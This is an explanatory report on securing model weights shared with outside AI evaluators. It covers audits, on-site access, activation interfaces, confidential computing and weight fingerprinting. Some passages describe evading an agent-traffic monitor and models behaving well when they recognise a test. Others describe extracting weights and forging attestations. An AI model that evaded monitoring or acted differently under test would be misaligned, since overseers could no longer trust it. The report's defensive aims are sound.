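Near the end, the engineers re-checked a sample of factories under both systems. One of the pollutants was particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

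| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New scheme | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories broke the particulate limit, while the re-checks showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new scheme cut such reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories in the new scheme, so the difference can't be explained by honest firms joining it and dishonest ones staying out.

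About six months after the last audits, a survey found that factories in the new scheme also polluted less than those in the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That slightly overstates the result, because the fall in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for those far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

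The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so they can't say which part of the scheme caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomised it. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Gujarat adopted a version of the scheme in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed price. India's national rules of 2025 copy only some of this. They provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.

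### Assigning inspectors to evaluators

Like Gujarat's auditors, a firm that inspects evaluators is tempted to write clean reports to keep its customers. Gujarat's regulator distrusted the audits and reviewed them mostly as a formality. A developer about to send out its weights will probably read the report more carefully, at least when it isn't holding up a launch, because the developer would lose its own property if the report were wrong.

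Re-checks would need to be more frequent for evaluators than for factories. An assessor who inspects three evaluators a year, with a one-in-five chance of a re-check each time, has a 51% chance (0.8³) of going the whole year without one. To bring that down to 10%, the fund would have to re-check more than half of all inspections. With so few evaluators, the fund could afford this, if it can find enough qualified people.

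Security is also harder to re-check than pollution. A factory's chimney will probably emit similar smoke ten days later, but a conscientious evaluator will have closed its old accounts by then, so the second inspector would find fewer faults even if the first was accurate. The first inspector could save a copy of the settings and account lists for the second to use alongside a visit. The fund should then pay inspectors for agreement with the re-check, as in Gujarat, because paying per fault would reward them for reporting trivial ones.

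Random assignment is also less useful when there are few candidates to draw from. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that in other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees, and it doubts that AI auditors could meet such a limit. An inspection firm that earned all its money from equal-sized clients would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven evaluators that hold weights.

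### When the evaluator is a government

A developer can make Larkmoor, a company with 12 staff, open its server cage. It has much less power over Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A state institute may keep classified material on its machines and is unlikely to let a foreign company's employees search them. Testing is mostly voluntary, so the developer can refuse to send the weights, but a government is harder to refuse than a small company.

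Governments check their own security. In Britain, independent reviewers assess important government computer systems under the GovAssure scheme. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in January 2025 that the reviewers had found significant gaps in 58 critical systems. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose inspector general must evaluate the department's information security every year. A developer could ask to see the findings on the machines that would hold its weights. It would learn something from them, but it would be relying on one part of a government to judge another.

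A secret agency can lose its most valuable files through ordinary carelessness. In 2016 a CIA employee copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish in March 2017. The agency's internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that there were no effective controls on portable drives. The system kept such poor records that the CIA didn't know about the theft until WikiLeaks published the material. US intelligence agencies were exempt from the security directives that bind civilian ones. An outside inspector who knew the faults of earlier evaluators would have checked for shared passwords, uncontrolled drives and poor records.

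One compromise is to use an assessor who has government security clearance and whom the developer accepts. The assessor would inspect the machines and tell the developer only whether they met the agreed requirements. If the government refuses, the developer should probably keep the weights and let the institute test the model some other way, as the British and American institutes already do. A written promise of secrecy still has value. In the *Monsanto* case, the Supreme Court held that the US government could owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing data the company had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality.

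### What inspection costs in money and days

Nobody appears to have published a price for inspecting the security of an AI evaluator. The nearest official figure is the Pentagon's $102,000 for a small contractor, of which the assessor gets about $31,000. If 20 evaluators each needed one such inspection a year, the assessors' fees would total $620,000. Split equally among five developers, that is $124,000 each, which is very little for companies with billions in revenue.

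A fund that paid only the assessor would leave the evaluator to pay the other $71,000, about 70% of the cost, which is a noticeable sum for a small non-profit. *Frontier AI Auditing* put Apollo Research's staff at roughly 15 to 20 people and METR's at 21 to 50. The fund could also offer grants for preparation, and developers would have good reason to agree because the grants would help protect their own model weights. Charging developers by revenue would be better than charging them per evaluator, which would give them a reason to use fewer.

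Time is the greater difficulty. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the EU Code's 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the British institute had even less time with Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluators got longer in 2026, including Transluce, which spent six weeks at OpenAI. But these arrangements involve working inside the developer's offices and can't be compared directly with the time allowed for testing a model before release.

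How much an inspection harms the testing depends on how long the testing lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a dangerous behaviour, an evaluator has a 10% chance of finding it on each day of testing, and an inspection takes two of those days.

| Time allowed | Chance of finding the behaviour, no days lost | Chance with two days lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 business days | 41% | 27% |
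| 20 business days | 88% | 85% |

Losing two days means losing 14 percentage points in a one-week test and 3 in a four-week test. A developer that allows only a week therefore has no time to spare for a security check during the test, while one that follows the EU Code does. Testing time is also short for reasons besides security. Charnock and colleagues cite the operational burden on developers and the pressure of release dates, and nothing public suggests that inspections limited the Claude tests to a week.

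Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation, and that outside assessments go ahead "without unnecessary barriers". Few developers would object to that wording, since the disagreement is over which barriers are necessary. Developers have serious concerns. Evaluators often receive versions of a model that don't refuse dangerous requests, along with details of how to get past its filters, and a leak of either would help criminals. Evaluators who work for several companies can unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Developers also have few staff who know how to set up secure access, and a model may change so much during a long test that the evaluator reports on the wrong version.

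Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by an evaluator unlikely and think ordinary precautions can address most of these concerns. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and one member of the developer's staff to coordinate the work. They base this on practice in other industries, where secrets are rarely as easy to copy as weights.

Much of the conflict disappears if the inspection takes place before a model is ready for testing. Larkmoor's first inspection came 15 business days before the transfer, three times as long as the whole testing period for the two Claude models, so an evaluator with a week's notice of a new model would not have time for it. An evaluator with a recent approval would need only a check of whatever had changed. A fault in the servers also needn't stop tests that don't use them. If Larkmoor's two-person rule fails,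 the transfer of the weights has to wait, but its researchers can question the model through the developer's own systems while an engineer fixes the fault.

### One inspection for several developers

If five developers each inspected OpenAI's four outside evaluators, they would carry out 20 inspections, mostly of the same offices and laptops. Sharing assessments would reduce this to four, plus a short visit whenever a developer sends weights to a new set of machines. The car industry's scheme, TISAX, already works this way for suppliers who handle several carmakers' secrets.

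Sharing assessments would also protect an evaluator's independence. If four developers have accepted an assessment and a fifth rejects it, the fifth would have to explain why. Separate inspections don't allow that comparison. The evaluator could add pressure by reporting with its results how many days of testing it lost to security objections. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND and others founded in December 2025, has a standard for the conditions of outside testing called AEF-1. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the standard covers limits on access.

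If developers share one assessment and the assessor overlooks a forgotten backup, the mistake affects all of them. Each may also look less carefully because it assumes the others have looked. The full report would help a thief, so developers should normally see only the results and the faults that affect their own weights. One developer might need protection against criminals and another against foreign intelligence services, so the report should record whether each requirement is met, instead of giving one overall pass or fail, and leave each developer to decide if that is enough. Separate decisions are also legally safer, since competitors who agree to shut out a supplier can break competition law.

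No existing body is an obvious choice to run the scheme. Evaluators run the AI Evaluator Forum, so developers might doubt its judgement of its own members' security. The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite weakness, because developers run it. Carmakers and suppliers jointly set up the association behind TISAX, and that arrangement seems better.

### Accrediting and overseeing the inspectors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme for people and organisations that audit AI developers, with a basic certificate and extra ones for specialties such as information security. Many of these auditors would be evaluators like METR and Apollo Research, so the programme could make a security assessment a condition of accreditation. An evaluator would then be assessed once, by a body that does not launch models itself.

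The proposal would also recruit graduate students and other academics to relieve the shortage of auditors. This would make security harder. The Pentagon's auditors found weak protection when they examined universities and research groups that held military files, and a student who tests models part-time may well do so from a university network. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let people without accreditation take part in limited roles. When those roles involve weights, they should work only on the accredited organisation's machines.

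Someone also has to check the inspectors. Brundage and his co-authors want governments to create an overseer for AI auditing modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress set up that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. An AI version would set standards, repeat some audits with a second team, and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. Its directors' independence would depend mostly on a rule that many of them come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for evaluators, which would gain business from compulsory audits but would also be subject to the overseer.

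The accounting board shows why re-checks matter. In 2024 it reported that audit firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023. The board tends to choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Listed companies pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory fee, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. This system has the re-checks used in Gujarat but lacks the random assignment and central payment of auditors.

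A new overseer would need legislation, and it would be a large institution to build for a few evaluators that might hold weights. It makes more sense if governments create one to oversee audits of developers and then add evaluators' security to its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several possible ways to pay auditors, including through insurers, regulators and an industry levy, but doesn't choose between them. It called for progress on the question by the end of 2026.

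In the meantime, a developer and an evaluator can copy part of Gujarat's scheme by contract. Each strikes any assessor it distrusts from a list of qualified firms, and they draw one of the remaining names by lot. The developer puts a fixed fee into escrow, which the assessor receives whatever it finds. A second firm from the list repeats some of the checks. The assessor would still be tempted to please the developer, because developers have more money and future work to offer than evaluators do. A developer in a hurry might want a lenient report, while one that wants to get rid of a critical evaluator might want a harsh report, so the second firm should look for exaggerated faults as well as missed ones.

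## Can weights be studied without being handed over?

Much of the inspector's work at Larkmoor, the fictional evaluator, was looking for copies of the weights, which would not have been there if the file had never left the developer. An evaluator can run a model and observe its internal computations on a machine from which it can't remove the weights. The developer then has to control what leaves that machine, which is usually easier than searching someone else's backups.

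### Working at the developer's premises

The evaluator's staff can study the weights at the developer's site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists controls that AI developers could borrow from industries where inspectors already work on site. The developer would lend the visitors laptops, escort them, keep them away from unrelated work and log what they do. Someone would screen their notes and data before these left the building. Patent courts use a strict version of this arrangement in software disputes. Under the rules of the federal court for northern California, the other side reads the source code on its owner's computers at a lawyer's office and takes no copies away.

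In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) considered on-site evaluation preferable but not yet feasible. A year later METR tried it, with one staff member spending three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The staff member found that changing a single setting could disguise an agent's traffic, so that much of it would probably have escaped monitoring. METR thought the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

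But visitors depend on the developer for everything they examine. On the six-day visit to OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could not query the model they were investigating or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too many records to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An evaluator on site runs its tests on the developer's machines, where the developer may be able to read them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' secrets, such as test questions they want to use again.

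When evaluators work at the developer's site, nobody has to search their offices for weights. The developer still has to vet them and check their devices, and it can't screen what they remember. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners must similarly wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues would also eventually like embedded evaluators to examine how developers protect their own weights.

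### Secure rooms and locked-down laptops

An evaluator in London may not want to spend a month in San Francisco. In a forum post prompted by the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use. Visitors leave phones and bags outside. The walls block sound and radio signals, guards watch the door, and staff regularly search the room for hidden devices. Auditors can work as they like inside. The main drawbacks are the expense of building the room and the inconvenience of working in it. The researchers didn't know whether a secure room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten, and they suggested sharing rooms that universities already have.

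If the weights are stored in the room, its operator is one more holder, and an inspector has to check its servers and backups, as at Larkmoor. If the room contains only screens connected to the developer's machines, it has no copy of the weights to steal.

A locked-down laptop works on the same principle but doesn't require the room. It has no working ports for drives or extra screens, and its software only identifies the user and connects to the developer's system. The developer can lock it remotely if the user's activity looks unusual.

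The screen is then the main way to get the weights out. If it shows 5,000 characters of raw data, or about 2.5 kilobytes, someone photographing one screenful a second would need 19 years to copy Larkmoor's 1.5-terabyte file. A thief who could make the laptop draw dense barcodes and film them at 100 kilobytes a second would need about 174 days, or 43 for a version compressed to a quarter of the size. The developer has to restrict what programs can draw on the screen as well as seal the sockets. A camera pointed at a laptop in a hotel room also leaves no trace in the developer's logs, so a room that somebody searches protects the weights better than a laptop alone.

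### An interface to the model's internals

A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator request particular measurements over the internet. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service led from Northeastern University, already does this with openly downloadable models. It runs short programs that researchers send inside the model and returns the internal states they asked for.

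Access to activations helps outsiders study models that behave well because they have noticed a test. Outsiders can't tell from a well-behaved answer alone why the model gave it, but in the activations they may find a pattern that appears only when the model recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify claims about whether humans could lose control of a model.

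The same measurements can give away some of the weights. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce another list:

y = Wx

An evaluator who sees x and y for enough different inputs can solve for W. If each list has 8,000 numbers, 8,000 independent inputs are enough to recover all 64 million weights in the table. Recording every x and y at two bytes per number takes 256 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The attack is harder in practice because real models put other operations between these steps, and an interface need not show both x and y for any step.

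A limit on exported data is a good defence, because nobody can learn more about the weights than the exported data can hold. An evaluator allowed to take out 1 gigabyte a day for 20 business days leaves with at most 20 gigabytes, or 1.3% of Larkmoor's file. But 20 gigabytes of well-chosen answers could still help someone train an imitation of the model.

The evaluator can run only the measurements that the developer has built, which is why Larkmoor borrowed the weights. The evaluator also has to show the developer its tests and trust that the server is running the right model. The developer has to trust that the evaluator's logins are secure, since a thief with one of them gets the same access as the evaluator. Somebody therefore still has to check the evaluator's accounts and laptops and read the logs of its users' requests, although no one needs to look for a copy of the weights.

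### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing lets the developer and the evaluator both send their secrets to a machine that neither of them can look inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The chip's maker burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's signature.
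2. When a protected area starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the area keeps in memory. It destroys the key when the area shuts down.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates a short code from it. Changing any part of the software changes the code.
4. The chip signs a report containing these codes. This is the attestation.
5. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature, compare the codes with those of the software they agreed on, and make sure the report is new by looking for a random number they have just supplied.
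6. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends its tests, both encrypted so that only the protected area can read them. The agreed program runs and releases only the agreed results.

The report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the agreed system allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the check and change the program. So people have to inspect the programs instead of the offices, by reading the source code, rebuilding it, and confirming that the rebuilt version gives the same codes.

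Each side may not want the other to read its code, because the software that runs a model reveals much of its design and an evaluator may want to keep its scoring method secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding tables of numbers, which can't send anything out of the machine.

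Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker, whose lowest-level software is closed. Methods of computing directly on encrypted data would remove the need for special hardware, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes them as still inefficient for large language models.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for using the same hardware to answer customers' requests while protecting their data, the model or both.

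### The 2026 proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, combines protected hardware with an interface to the model's internals and controls on how results leave the system. The setup is meant for questions that black-box testing can't reliably answer, such as whether a model is hiding an ability or whether a developer has really removed dangerous knowledge.

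Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget how to culture a pathogen. The model now gives wrong answers, but the training might only have suppressed the right ones. An evaluator could use the three parts of the proposal to find out, as follows.

The weights go into a protected area of the hardware after both sides have checked its attestation. The developer then knows that the evaluator can't read the weights, and the evaluator knows which model it is testing.

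The proposal includes a standard interface, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, that gives the evaluator analytical signals but never the weights. For example, the evaluator could have the model read 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the pathogen and record the activations at one layer. It would then train a small program, inside the protected area, to predict the right answers from the activations, and test it on questions held back from training. If the program did much better than guessing while the model itself did not, the model would probably still contain the knowledge. A standard interface would let an evaluator reuse such a test with another developer, and reviewers would have one set of code to check.

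**A controlled exit** limits how much data an attacker could extract, because everything the evaluator takes out must pass through it. In this test, the evaluator needs only a few percentages, so the activations behind them, which might fill gigabytes, can stay inside. The exit should limit the amount of data as well as check for suspicious files, because a dishonest evaluator could disguise pieces of the weights as test results.

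The proposal includes three ways to set up the equipment, which distribute trust differently in the hope that more developers will take part. It rates the protected hardware as ready for production. The interface, which makes deep access possible, is the least proven part because it still has to be built and tested. The next step would be a small pilot facility.

Some of it has been tested, though. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a similar design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Its interface would let an evaluator record the model's activations, shift them in a chosen direction to see how the answers change, calculate gradients, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handles each piece of text. Pour Demain tested the British AI Security Institute's open-source tool for such measurements on protected hardware.

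### What the trials have run

| Trial | Model | Secrets at stake | Slowdown from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, 2024 | GPT-2, a small public model | None; five rows of a public biology dataset | Not given; the run took under two hours |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips | None; anyone can download the model | About 7% in ordinary use, 33% with internal measurements |
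| Google DeepMind with two evaluators, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size unpublished, on one Nvidia H100 chip | Google's weights and the evaluators' questions | Under 5%, a figure from Nvidia that the pilot did not measure |

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran the technical side of the 2024 trial. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code, but the two organisations jointly approved every computation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not meet its main goal because it used public material.

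*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the Gemini pilot in August. The pilot used real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI, tested the model with unused questions from a private safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. Neither organisation could see the weights, and Google was not supposed to see the questions or the answers.

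But Google also owned the data centre and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust it more than the design intends. Gemini's software uses some proprietary operations that Google considered too much work to replace for the pilot, so nobody outside Google could check all of the code, and AVERI went ahead knowing this. The pilot is decent evidence that an evaluator can keep its questions secret from a developer it mostly trusts, but much weaker evidence that a developer could safely put its weights on someone else's machine, because Google's weights never left Google's cloud. The evaluators also saw only the model's answers, not its activations.

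The chip in the Gemini pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model was probably less than a tenth of the size of Larkmoor's file. Pour Demain's test is a better guide to how much deep access slows a large model. Normally a graphics chip records the instructions for producing a word and replays them, which greatly reduces traffic with the main processor. The measuring tool has to interrupt each step to copy out the activations, so it switches the replay off. Every instruction then crosses the link between the two chips separately, and protected hardware encrypts that link.

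McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings that apparently come from a second model. An ordinary run took 0.445 seconds, a run with the measuring tool took 1.567, and a run with both the tool and the protection took 2.168. The tool made runs take 3.5 times as long, and the protection added 38% to that. An evaluator with one week of testing would therefore gain far more from a faster tool than from faster encryption. Both authors work for Tinfoil, which hosted the test, so they have a reason to understate how much the protection slows the model, but they published the breakdown. They think changes to the tool could remove part of the slowdown.

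People's time may cost more than computing time. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, so a second evaluation should be cheaper once the software and contracts exist. The signed results could also be useful to the public. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry where users could confirm that the model they are using has passed a given test.

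### Attacks on the hardware

Attacks that academic teams published in 2025 suggest that a cloud company could break the protection without colluding with the chip's maker, contrary to what Trask and colleagues argue. Someone who can open a server can put a small device between the processor and its memory and watch or alter the encrypted traffic, using equipment that costs under $1,000. In the most serious attacks, the researchers recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. A dishonest host with such a key could forge a report for a machine with no protection, and a developer who checked the report would send the weights to that machine. Intel and AMD don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind.

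The problem remained open in 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that confidential computing typically gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that servers need enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. Attackers don't always have to open the machine, because its protected areas can leak information through the timing of their work or the power they use (*Agentic Witnessing*, 2026).

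Someone therefore has to visit the data centre to check the enclosures, the cameras and the list of people with keys. Whose secrets are at risk also depends on who hosts the protected machine. A developer that hosts it already has the weights, but could physically attack the machine to get the evaluator's tests. An evaluator that hosts it could take the weights the same way, and a neutral host could take either. For a developer worried mainly about its weights, hosting the machine itself is the safest choice, and it can partly reduce the evaluator's risk by letting it inspect the building.

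The workshop report also says that confidential computing is not yet practical for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes. This seems to conflict with the ICML proposal's claim that the hardware is ready for production. Both may be right, since GLM-5.1 would fill about three-quarters of a terabyte at one byte per weight, but a developer with a bigger model should ask for a trial at full size.

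Governments face a harder version of this problem when rival states want to test each other's models without seeing the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied this case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They concluded that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and that physical inspection can often stand in for technology that isn't ready. They based this on published research and conversations with experts rather than tests, but the attacks of 2025 support it. Their conclusions apply only partly to evaluators, because a developer can choose where the protected machine goes, while a state checking a rival may have to rely on machines in the rival's buildings. A developer that expects foreign intelligence services to try to steal its weights still faces the same kind of attacker.

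### UK Biobank's change of method

Medical research has already moved from sending data to researchers to having them analyse it where it is stored. UK Biobank holds genetic, medical and lifestyle data on about 500,000 British volunteers. For years it let approved researchers download data after their institutions had signed an agreement on how to use it. In 2021 it opened an online platform where researchers run their programs next to the data, and this has since become the normal way to work. UK Biobank made the change partly for security and partly because the complete genomes of half a million people are too large for most universities to store.

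Researchers now have to use the platform's tools and pay for computing that they might once have done for free on a university machine. The change also doesn't remove copies downloaded earlier. UK Biobank can ask a university to delete its old copy but, like a developer holding a deletion certificate, has to trust that the university did so. An AI developer that plans to host evaluations should therefore start before it has sent out many copies.

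Researchers also need to export their results, so a health data platform relies on people or software to check the exports. A few lines of text can identify a patient and reveal a diagnosis, so limiting the amount of exported data does little to protect patients. Such a limit protects model weights much better, because a few megabytes of a 1.5-terabyte model are almost useless.

### Marking the copies that do leave

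Some holders still need the file, such as a bank that runs a model on its own network. A developer can put a fingerprint in each recipient's copy, as Mistral said it had done with the Miqu copy. The fingerprint can show whose copy leaked, but it doesn't prevent a leak.

One method is to change the weights very slightly. For each holder, the developer generates a secret pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each of n chosen weights, and raises or lowers each weight by a tiny amount ε accordingly. If a copy turns up online, the developer subtracts the original weights from it and calculates

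m = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ)

where sᵢ is +1 or −1 in the pattern under test, w′ᵢ is a weight in the leaked copy and wᵢ is the original. For the holder whose copy leaked, m is close to ε. For everyone else it is close to zero.

Compressing the model erases a simple mark, such as a serial number in the last digits of a few weights. A mark spread over many weights lasts longer because the rounding errors mostly cancel out. If rounding shifts each weight by a random amount 100 times as large as ε, the error in m is 100ε/√n. With a million marked weights, that error is 0.1ε, a tenth the size of the mark.

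Further training is more dangerous to the mark because it changes the weights in ways that aren't random, and a thief who wants to remove the model's refusals will probably do some anyway. A thief who suspects a mark can also add errors to the weights on purpose, though this makes the model somewhat worse. Reordering the model's internal units doesn't change its answers, but the developer has to undo the reordering before it can compare the weights. If two holders average their copies, both marks survive at half strength, and the developer can still identify both holders by comparing the weights.

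The developer can instead train each copy to answer a meaningless phrase with a particular word. This response often survives rounding of the weights, but further training can remove it. The developer can check for it without having the leaked file. If a rival sells access to a stolen copy, the developer can buy an account and type in the phrase, though a rival that suspects a mark could screen out odd prompts.
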